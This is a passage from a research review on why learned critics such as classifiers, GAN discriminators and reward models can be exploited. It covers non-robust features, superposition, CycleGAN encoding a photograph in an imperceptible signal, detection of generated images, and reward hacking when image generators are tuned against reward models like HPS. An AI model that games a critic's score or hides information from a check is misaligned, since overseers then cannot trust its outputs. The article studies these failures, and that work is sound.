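| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

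Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network learned to recognize trucks although every training image labelled "truck" showed something else. The restricted ImageNet scores are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the dataset's 203 underlying categories. Answering "dog" every time would score about 58% if each category had the same number of test images.

The fixed targets give lower scores but stronger evidence. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the labels, but the attack can add a faint trace of them. For instance, pushing a picture of a dog towards "plane" might make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from such traces. A linear classifier trained on the random-target set using only ten provably robust features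 scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak too. Part of the 63.3% therefore comes from robust features.

The same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, when it learned from the fixed-target set. In that set, the visible features consistently point to the wrong class, and the perturbations are too small to reverse this. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had built the fixed-target set largely for this reason.

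Ilyas and colleagues also used a test set with the labels shifted in the same way as in training, on which a network that had learned from the visible content would do well. The network trained on fixed targets gave the shifted label 16.2% of the time and the true one 43.7% of the time. When they made the perturbations with a robust classifier, the result reversed to 65.5% shifted and 5.8% true. The network thus learned about the target class from perturbations of that size only when they came from an ordinary classifier. To rule out overfitting to a much-used test set, they also tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, where the fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target one 55%.

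Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images the first got wrong, with the wrong labels and unaltered pixels, reached 49.7% accuracy. Wallace called this distillation, meaning that information about the first network passes to the second through the labels. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified real digits with 91% accuracy.

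Engstrom and colleagues accepted the results but explained them with their own hypothesis, that features pass between the networks. Developers often train one critic on another model's judgements. Under either interpretation, Wallace's experiments suggest that such a critic can inherit features that nobody would find by reading the labels. Neither side tested this on reward models.

### Exploits that carry no useful feature

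Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some attacks work without any useful feature. Nakkiran attacked a classifier $f$ while requiring ten similar classifiers $f_i$ to keep giving the correct label $y$. The search minimized

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the classification error. The attack misled $f$ 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Training on these images with fixed target labels also failed to teach the true classes. The new network scored 2.5% on true labels and 75.9% on shifted ones.

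Nakkiran's replication with standard attacks qualifies this finding. Under a per-pixel limit, the network scored 23.7% on true labels and 40.4% on shifted ones, so it relied more on visible features than on fragile ones. Under a straight-line limit of 2.5, it scored 33.2% on true labels and 27.3% on shifted ones, so it relied more on fragile features. When the two kinds of feature conflict, which one has more influence evidently depends on the attack and the network.

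Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training images mislabelled. A simple rule can still classify these images correctly after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once the network had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorized the mislabelled images. Human preferences are noisy too, so a reward model trained to fit every comparison might also become fragile, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

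Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that developers therefore can't eliminate the vulnerability by fixing bugs alone. This settles most of the dispute, because Nakkiran also holds that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others don't. It is still unclear how often optimization finds each kind.

Crawford and colleagues estimated the proportions. For each network they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights, and compared the group's average output $\tilde f$ on the original and the attacked image:

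$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}}) \,\Vert\, \tilde f(x_{\text{attacked}})\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two sets of probabilities are, and $\rho$ is its usual value for two natural images of the classes concerned. A value near 1 means the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class. A value near 0 means the attack works on only one network, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug.

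Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 51.4% had a value below 0.05 when each pixel could change by 1 brightness step. The share fell to 32.3% at 3 steps, 10.4% at 5 and 0.1% at 8. Stronger optimization therefore more often finds patterns that sibling networks share, rather than a fault in one particular network. This means that a second copy used to check a critic will miss more exploits as the optimization gets stronger.

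The bugs are also easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made examples with Nakkiran's method, then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to them. After these changes, about 86% of the images went back to their original label, while standard attacks kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Rescoring an image after such changes should catch many bugs but would miss most exploits based on shared features.

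Changes to training can also separate the two. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to keep its error low even when its weights change slightly. At 1 brightness step, it cut the share of bugs from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the average straight-line change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

### Features that share too little room

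Superposition offers an explanation that does not start from the data. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions in a layer, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ from the layer's activity $h$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

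Interference is the total amount that other features add to the reading for feature $j$ because they overlap with it. It is usually small because most features are inactive in any one image. But if 100 unrelated features each overlap with $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for $j$ by 1. The change looks like noise because the features it alters have no common meaning.

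Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. When they increased superposition by making features rarer in the data, the networks generally became easier to attack, except for a dip at one particular arrangement of features. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features, and these reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. In the network's last stage, attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones.

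This supports superposition as one cause but does not show how much of the vulnerability it explains, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network. They think superposition can also account for the results with wrongly labelled datasets, since a new network would still learn something from an attack made of interfering but useful features. The two accounts differ in what an exploit of a critic contains, because a non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense predicts the label in natural images, while interference can raise a score through features unrelated to quality.

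### When a second critic has the same blind spots

Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks, because separately trained networks should find many of the same useful patterns. To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target set they had made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 misled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the set were also misled more often. Five architectures are weak evidence of a correlation, but Engstrom and colleagues found that Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and networks did not learn from them.

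If critics behave the same way, agreement between two that learned from similar data is weak evidence that a rise in score is real.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that how well adversarial examples transfer between networks depends more on the training method than on the architecture. They compared supervised learning, which predicts labels, with three methods that learn without them. Contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Examples made for a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to two other supervised architectures. Examples transferred poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s.

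Li and colleagues also tested whether fragile features are useful outside the method that produced them. They trained networks by all four methods on robust and non-robust versions of the data, then measured how well a simple linear classifier could predict an image's class from what each network had learned. They divided that accuracy by the accuracy with normal images and took the lowest of the four ratios.

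| Data | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the 43.7%, which came from supervised training throughout, but it narrows "useful" to mean useful under that kind of training. The same limit applies to Crawford and colleagues' measure, because five networks trained identically could share a shortcut that networks trained differently would not use. The result is encouraging for held-out evaluators, and it fits the earlier finding that reselected faces improved the distance far more under another ImageNet network than under CLIP.

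Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, traced transfer to the arrangement of features inside networks. They built a task in which the right answer is the class with the most evidence in the input, and forced the network to compress its input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the compression matrix and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the true and target classes, the most efficient attack is

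$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by following the gradient pointed almost exactly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

They then varied the statistics of the training data. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When correlations tied all the classes together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Natural data are full of correlations, so critics trained on the same data may arrange their features similarly even if their developers never share weights.

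The evidence from real images is weaker. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted the structure of attacks well when the last layer had 2 dimensions, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was 0.16 with 10 dimensions, one for each class. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

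### Robust classifiers as critics

If a critic ignores fragile features, raising its score should require changes that people can recognize. The dataset construction also tests this, because it optimizes an image until a classifier responds to it as it would to a chosen target. When Ilyas and colleagues ran it from random noise on CIFAR-10, the results resembled the target images with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one. Li and colleagues saw the same on Tiny-ImageNet. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, images looked like their targets only when the network was itself adversarially trained. The network trained on robustified images withstood small attacks, but images optimized using it still resembled their starting points, so modest resistance is not enough to make the changes recognizable.

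Ilyas and colleagues credit earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues with observing that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people. Stevinson and colleagues also cite 2019 work by Santurkar and colleagues for this. The two-Gaussian model offers an explanation. In the worst case, robust training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the two classes, so following the gradient moves an image from one class towards the other.

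Style transfer comes closer to the ordinary use of a critic. Software repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by changing its pixels until certain layers of a network respond as they do to the painting. Engstrom and colleagues report that this fails completely with an ordinary ResNet and works with a robust one, as Reiichiro Nakano had shown. It also works with VGG and AlexNet, two older networks that are not much more robust overall. To explain this, they measured how far a small attack could move each layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the layer's outputs for two images. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as the robust ResNet's, and style transfer succeeded with these early layers but not with later ones. A critic may therefore need to be robust only in the layers it scores with. Checkerboard patterns still appeared with AlexNet and robust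 networks, so a robust critic can also leave artifacts, but people can see them.

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on normal images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.25% to 90.83% for Ilyas and colleagues, and from 94.1% to 87.8% for Crawford and colleagues, who used a different distance limit. Adversarial training also takes more computation, since the seven search steps that Ilyas and colleagues ran before each update require roughly eight times as many gradient calculations. Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional problem in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. Gorton and Lewis are less optimistic, because if superposition lets a network hold more features, removing it to gain robustness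 lowers the network's capacity.

Adversarial training also gives only partial protection. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy under attacks of 8 brightness steps, 14.2% under 16 and 1.4% under 32. These figures come from one standard network and are not the best achieved, but Salvatore and colleagues also found in their 2026 measurements that the most resistant of 18 networks was far from matching natural photographs. In a 2025 review of defences, Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant method. They list formal verification and randomized smoothing as alternatives that provide guarantees. Randomized smoothing is a form of the averaging over noisy copies that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

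An optimized system can usually change its outputs by far more than 32 brightness steps, so a robust critic cannot guarantee that a higher score means better quality. But the image experiments suggest that the changes such a critic rewards will be easier for people to see, which makes a human check more likely to catch them.

### From classifiers to reward models

The classifier results bear most directly on critics that score images. People can recognize the objects in CIFAR-10, so the images contain visible features that a classifier could use, but ordinary training still gave weight to patterns that people would take for noise. An image reward model learns from human choices in a similar way and often starts from a network trained on other images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also reports the effect in medical images, where the fragile features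 look like noise once isolated.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models outperform standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard models on these images. If image critics make similar errors, picking the highest-scoring of many generated images could favour the ones on which those errors are largest.

These percentages do not carry over to a generator trained against a critic. In nearly all these experiments, researchers changed one image at a time along the gradient, often within a small distance limit. A generator has to produce the pattern through its own weights, for many prompts, and often without the gradient. None of these studies trained a generator against the classifier, so they do not show how often training would find the fragile features or how much of any rise in score those features would account for.

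Preferences also differ from object classes. Ilyas and colleagues could keep an image's visible content fixed and test its other features. Two answers from a language model may differ in several visible ways, like the two about the South African president, and no test set gives their true quality independently of someone's judgement. An equivalent of the fixed-target experiment would need pairs of answers in which one is better in every way people value and only unnoticed patterns favour the other.

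Language models do meet one condition for interference. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B represents a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. A reward model built on such a network would start with the same overlap. But an attacker can't make tiny adjustments to text, as they can to an image, to activate many features slightly.

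## Experiments on generators trained together with their critics

Developers retrain a GAN's discriminator throughout training on the generator's latest images, whereas the networks attacked in the experiments on image classifiers almost always stayed fixed. If the generator starts to exploit a pattern, that pattern appears in images labelled "generated", and the discriminator can learn to penalize it. One might therefore expect retraining to remove the discriminator's blind spots.

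The two networks compete over a single quantity, which training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise and the generator $G$ to lower:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

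$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_G$ describe how likely $x$ is among real and generated images. Suppose a blemish occurs in 90% of generated images and 1% of real ones. A discriminator that judged by the blemish alone would give an image containing it a 1.1% chance of being real, so the generator's loss would improve a great deal without it. If the generator matches the real data perfectly, $D^*$ is 0.5 everywhere. An ideal discriminator would leave no lasting blind spot for a generator to exploit.

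### How retraining can fail

In practice, discriminators forget earlier generated images because they train only on the current generator's output. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes discriminators that misclassify images from earlier versions of the generator. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) points out that the generator can then return to outputs the discriminator once recognized, and training may cycle. Improvement in the generator can also encourage forgetting. According to *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018), a discriminator facing a perfect generator doesn't need to retain any meaningful representation of images, since 0.5 is always the right answer. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) reduced the forgetting by also training the discriminator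 to recognize how far an image had been rotated.

A discriminator may also have more weaknesses than retraining can remove. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, argue that even if it learns to recognize certain adversarial patterns, the generator will easily find others. Suppose the discriminator's output changes by at most $L_D$ per unit of change in the image, and the image by at most $L_G$ per unit of change in the generator's weights $w$. Turning a verdict of "generated" into "real" then requires a weight change of at least

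$$\lVert \Delta w \rVert \gtrsim \frac{1}{L_D L_G}$$

If the discriminator responds steeply to small changes in an image, a tiny step may be enough to fool it, and the two networks can keep adjusting to each other without the images improving much. When Liu and Hsieh used adversarial training to make the discriminator more robust, the GAN converged three to seven times faster. This fits their argument, but the evidence is indirect, because a less steep discriminator could also help by giving the generator smoother gradients.

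### The photograph hidden in the map

The clearest example of an imperceptible signal that arose in ordinary training comes from CycleGAN, a system that converts one kind of image into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Two discriminators check whether the results look like real maps and real photographs. A further term, the cycle loss, requires each image to survive a round trip:

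$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

The designers hoped this would make the map preserve the photograph's layout. But many photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places, fit the same map, so a map with no hidden information doesn't contain enough to recover the original.

The reconstructions were still nearly identical to the originals, even for photographs that the system had not trained on. In one case, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared exactly in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the generated map, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way did not have this pattern.

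They then measured how much the reconstruction changed when they added random noise $z$ to the map:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x)) \rVert_1$$

The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness steps. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, correlated over two pixels or more, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph therefore lay in a faint, fine-grained signal, and $G$ depended much less on the map's visible shapes.

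Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a grass field at two different places and recorded how each tree changed the signal in the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. But adding one of these changes to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

They also attacked $G$ directly. Starting from an arbitrary map, they followed the gradient to find a map $y$ that minimized $\lVert G(y) - x^* \rVert$ for a photograph $x^*$ of their choice. Changes too small to see were enough to make $G$ produce that photograph from virtually any map. Because the cycle loss has the same form as the quantity minimized in this search, they describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack by $F$ on $G$, in which $G$ cooperates because training adjusts its weights to lower the same loss. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to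 produce a convincing photograph, so training made $G$ easier to exploit.

The exploited network here is $G$, the second translator, and the score it helps to improve is the reconstruction error. The hidden signal did not have to raise the discriminators' scores, only to avoid lowering them much. Conditions were also unusually favourable to a hidden signal, because the cycle loss required information that a map could not carry without one, and $G$ adapted to read it. A quality critic normally has no such requirement, and nobody trains it to help the generator. CycleGAN therefore shows that ordinary training can find an imperceptible signal, but it is little evidence of how often this happens with quality critics.

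Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminators fail to detect the faint added signal because they never receive a real and a generated image of the same content. The same behaviour occurred in two other translation systems, UNIT and a version of MUNIT with a cycle loss. In one example from a driving game, CycleGAN labelled a car as building and tree, yet reconstructed the car perfectly.

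Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. One adds random noise to the translated image before reconstruction, so that a faint signal gets lost. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction together and guesses which is which. They tested both on translating images of one computer-generated actor into images of another. Sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 with the first defence and 2.4 with the second. Blocking the hidden signal also improved the translation itself, reducing its error from 32.5 to 22.2 and 23.6 respectively.

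Label maps use a small set of colours, so the researchers could check translations into them more directly. They replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest permitted one, which removes faint variations, and then reconstructed the photograph. This showed that a network trained with the second defence relied more on the visible labels but still tended to hide road markings in the faint variations.

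### Droplets in StyleGAN

Some artifacts that remain after training against a discriminator are easy for people to see. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) examined blobs resembling water droplets that appeared in most images from the face generator StyleGAN. Even when the droplet wasn't visible in the final image, it was present in the network's internal feature maps at resolutions of 64 by 64 and above. The paper calls the artifact "puzzling, as the discriminator should be able to detect it".

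"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the droplet-like artifacts in StyleGAN's images to a step that rescales every feature map to a standard mean and variance, which erases information about the maps' relative strengths. The paper hypothesizes that the generator preserves this information by creating a strong local spike. For example, if one value is raised to 640 in a map of 4,096 values with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the whole map becomes about 10. After rescaling, the other values have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so the generator can control their strength by changing the height of the spike.

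When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization, the droplets disappeared completely. To keep the control over image style that the normalization had provided, they then replaced it with a milder correction to the network's weights, based on the signal's expected size instead of its actual values. The droplets did not return. The repair barely changed FID on faces, which went from 4.40 to 4.39.

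In perhaps one image in a thousand, the original generator failed to form a droplet, and the image came out severely corrupted. This suggests that the discriminator's training signal did not eliminate the droplets because, in this architecture, removing one without other changes would have made the image much worse. The droplet was useful to the generator's internal workings, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the discriminator gave higher scores to droplets themselves.

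### Checkerboards and frequency spectra

Other traces show up in an image's frequency spectrum, which records how much of its variation comes from broad, gradual changes (low frequencies) and how much from fine detail (high frequencies). In photographs, power falls steeply towards the high frequencies. Generators tend to disturb this pattern when they enlarge a small internal image step by step. One method of enlargement inserts zeros between neighbouring values. If a row of $N$ values $a_j$ has the spectrum $\hat a_k$, the row of $2N$ values has the spectrum

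$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} e^{-2\pi i\, jk/N}\, a_j = \hat a_{k \bmod N}$$

The old spectrum therefore appears twice, and the second copy adds fine detail that was not in the original. This detail can leave a checkerboard pattern unless later layers smooth it away.

Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, measured each image's power at each level of detail and fitted a linear classifier to these numbers alone. The classifier separated faces made by StyleGAN2 from photographs with 98% to 99% accuracy. StyleGAN2 had the best FID of any generator at the time, and people found its faces hard to tell from real ones.

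Either the generator or the discriminator could be at fault, so Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested them separately. They first trained a generator to reproduce ten images, with a penalty for errors in each pixel and no discriminator. Generators that enlarged by inserting zeros between values produced checkerboards. These vanished when the loss also penalised errors in the logarithm of the spectrum, which gives more weight to faint frequencies, so the generator could avoid the pattern if the loss was sensitive to it. Bilinear interpolation, which enlarges by averaging neighbouring values, had the opposite problem of too little fine detail, and the extra penalty helped it less.

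One experiment tested the discriminator by removing the generator and adjusting the pixels of ten images directly, using only the discriminator's gradient. Some test images contained two equally strong bands, one at low and one at high frequencies. The gradient corrected both bands at about the same pace, but faint frequencies stayed wrong. High frequencies are faint in photographs, which explains why discriminators had seemed unable to detect fine detail. This result is compatible with adversarial examples, since a network can react strongly to some faint patterns and still ignore others that would help it.

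A natural remedy is a critic that takes an image's spectrum as input. An earlier proposal, described in *Image Generation Models* (2026), added a penalty to the generator's loss when the spectra of its images differed from those of real images. Jung and Keuper objected that the penalty pushed every image towards the average spectrum. They instead used a second discriminator on the spectrum, which has only 47 weights for images 64 pixels wide. Schwarz and colleagues added such a discriminator to StyleGAN2 and tested how often a classifier could identify the generated images from their spectra, where 50% would be ideal.

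| Images | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with spectral discriminator | FID, original | FID, with spectral discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 pixels | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 pixels | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1,024 pixels | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The traces became weaker but remained, and FID got worse in all three cases. This is partly because the second discriminator averages the spectrum over all directions, so images that look very different can have the same profile.

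### Exploited critic or limited generator

An artifact in a GAN's output does not show that the generator exploited its critic. In the two-feature model, exploitation requires the critic to give some weight to the unwanted feature. A critic that gives the feature no weight won't correct the artifact, but it also won't train the generator to produce more of it.

StyleGAN's design caused other faults. Teeth stayed aligned with the camera when the head turned, which Karras and colleagues attributed to a training schedule that raised the resolution in stages. After they replaced this schedule, the new network's images still looked like sharpened versions of lower-resolution ones. The network made fuller use of the highest resolution once they doubled the number of feature maps in its high-resolution layers.

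| Artifact | Evidence about its cause | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph hidden in a map | Faint noise destroys the reconstruction | Exploitation of the second translator |
| Droplets | They vanish without the normalization step | A workaround for the generator's architecture |
| Checkerboards | They vanish with a loss sensitive to faint frequencies | A flaw of enlargement that the discriminator corrects poorly |
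| Misaligned teeth | They arise with staged training | A limit of the training schedule |
| Missing fine detail | A larger network uses the full resolution more | A limit of the generator's capacity |

More capacity does not always help, however. Jung and Keuper gave the generator of a small GAN extra layers for repairing its spectrum. This improved FID, the usual metric of image quality, from 18.4 to 15.5, but it also made the images easier for software to recognize, raising their spectral classifier's accuracy from 86% to 98%. The result again suggests that the signal from the discriminator is weak.

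None of these GAN experiments shows that a generator raised its discriminator's score through a pattern humans cannot see. To test this directly, researchers could remove the pattern from generated images and check whether the discriminator's score falls.

### Software detection of current image generators

Most current image generators use diffusion, which turns noise into an image step by step, and their main training does not use a discriminator. Their images still contain traces that software can detect, although detectors often fail on images from generators they were not trained for. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, and the same number of real images. They tested 15 published detectors as released, and none exceeded 55.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the detectors recognized at most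 0.2% of the generated images.

After training on 5% of the collection, the paper's own detector reached 88.5% on the rest. Its spectral part alone reached 70.6%, but it works on reduced images, which lack the finest detail. On two other collections, the full detector scored only 69.8% and 68.3%.

How well detectors identify images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 depends heavily on their training data. Ding and colleagues included images from this generator in their training set, and their detector ranked them almost perfectly against real ones, with an average precision of 99.9%. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), where detectors had no training images from the generators under test, the best accuracy on GPT-Image-1.5 was 77.5%. The comparison is imperfect because Ding and colleagues took all their GPT-Image-1.5 images from one earlier benchmark,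 and their detector may have learned that benchmark's peculiarities. In the 2026 study, accuracies on the newer GPT-Image-2 ranged from 49% to 76%, while the best detector scored nearly 100% on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, also found that existing detectors do worse on images from GPT Image2 and Google's Nano Banana2.

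In *SciFigDetect* (2026), one detector recognized 95% of scientific figures from a GPT model but only 12% of those from a Banana model. The detector most accurate on clean figures fell to around 70% accuracy after JPEG or WebP compression.

Detectors built on large general-purpose vision models can do much better. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained one on images from a single old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on images from ten generators, including two released in late 2025 and early 2026. The best version scored a generated image higher than a real one 99.5% of the time on average. This measure does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it is not comparable with the accuracies above. The test also did not include the GPT or Nano Banana models.

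To find out what such detectors respond to, Cozzolino and colleagues had a diffusion model regenerate real photographs without changing their content. The detector still gave the copies higher scores for "generated" than the originals. They then swapped frequency bands between each photograph and its copy. The detector's output depended on the low and middle frequencies, and replacing only the copy's lowest frequencies with those of the real photograph could change the output to "real". This explains why the detector still works after resizing and JPEG compression, which mainly remove fine detail.

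At the other end of the spectrum, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found a small rise in power at the very highest frequencies. It appeared in GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. They attribute it to the networks' nonlinear steps, which create new frequencies much as squaring a wave does:

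$$\cos^2(kt) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2kt)$$

In the image decoder tested, removing these steps almost eliminated the rise, and replacing the trained weights with random ones made it much weaker. The rise therefore comes from a combination of architecture and training. Because it appears in such different systems, an exploited discriminator is an unlikely explanation.

Many diffusion systems work on a compressed version of the image and use an autoencoder to convert it back into pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attributed 97% of the spectral change in the unedited parts of altered photographs to this conversion. Developers often train the autoencoder partly against a discriminator, so this learned critic could contribute to the change, but the 97% figure does not separate its effect from that of compression.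 Autoencoders cannot explain every detectable trace, since one of the generators whose images Cozzolino and colleagues detected almost perfectly works directly on pixels. Cozzolino and colleagues regard the origin of the low-frequency traces as an open problem.

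## Experiments on image generators tuned to reward models and quality metrics

Many developers of image generators add a training stage in which a learned critic scores the generator's images. The critic is usually a reward model such as HPSv2 or PickScore, both versions of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which of two images people will choose for the same prompt. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the critic normally stays fixed, so this training doesn't correct weaknesses in the critic that the generator starts to exploit.

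Two methods from 2023 shaped this work. DDPO treats the steps that turn noise into an image as a series of decisions and applies reinforcement learning to them. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. DRaFT passes the reward model's gradient back through those steps, and it raised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. In their comparison, the images improved at first, then became nearly identical, with high scores.

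Most recent studies use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, and the reward model gives each a score $R_i$. Training then computes an advantage for each image:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The images in a group must differ for this to work, so some versions add random noise at each generation step.

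### One generator, several reward models

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the open generator Janus-Pro on different critics and compared the results. The critics included HPS, which predicts human preference; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a multimodal language model adapted to judge whether an image matches its prompt. One run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but under HPS alone the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

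Each run mainly raised the score it trained on and scores that measure something similar. Training on the detector or ORM lowered preference and aesthetic scores. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores but made the images match their prompts less well. PickScore also predicts human preferences, but it did not rise consistently in any run, which suggests that much of the gain in HPS was specific to HPS.

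Tuning on HPS made the images vivid and over-saturated, while tuning on the detector or ORM led to simple scenes built around one object. Under every reward, some images contained impossible structures, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether critics penalize such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. The eight existing critics they tested gave the artifact-free image the higher score 39% to 68% of the time, counting a tie as half. The table shows some of the results, including those for ArtifactReward, a detector they built.

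| Critic | Artifact-free image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

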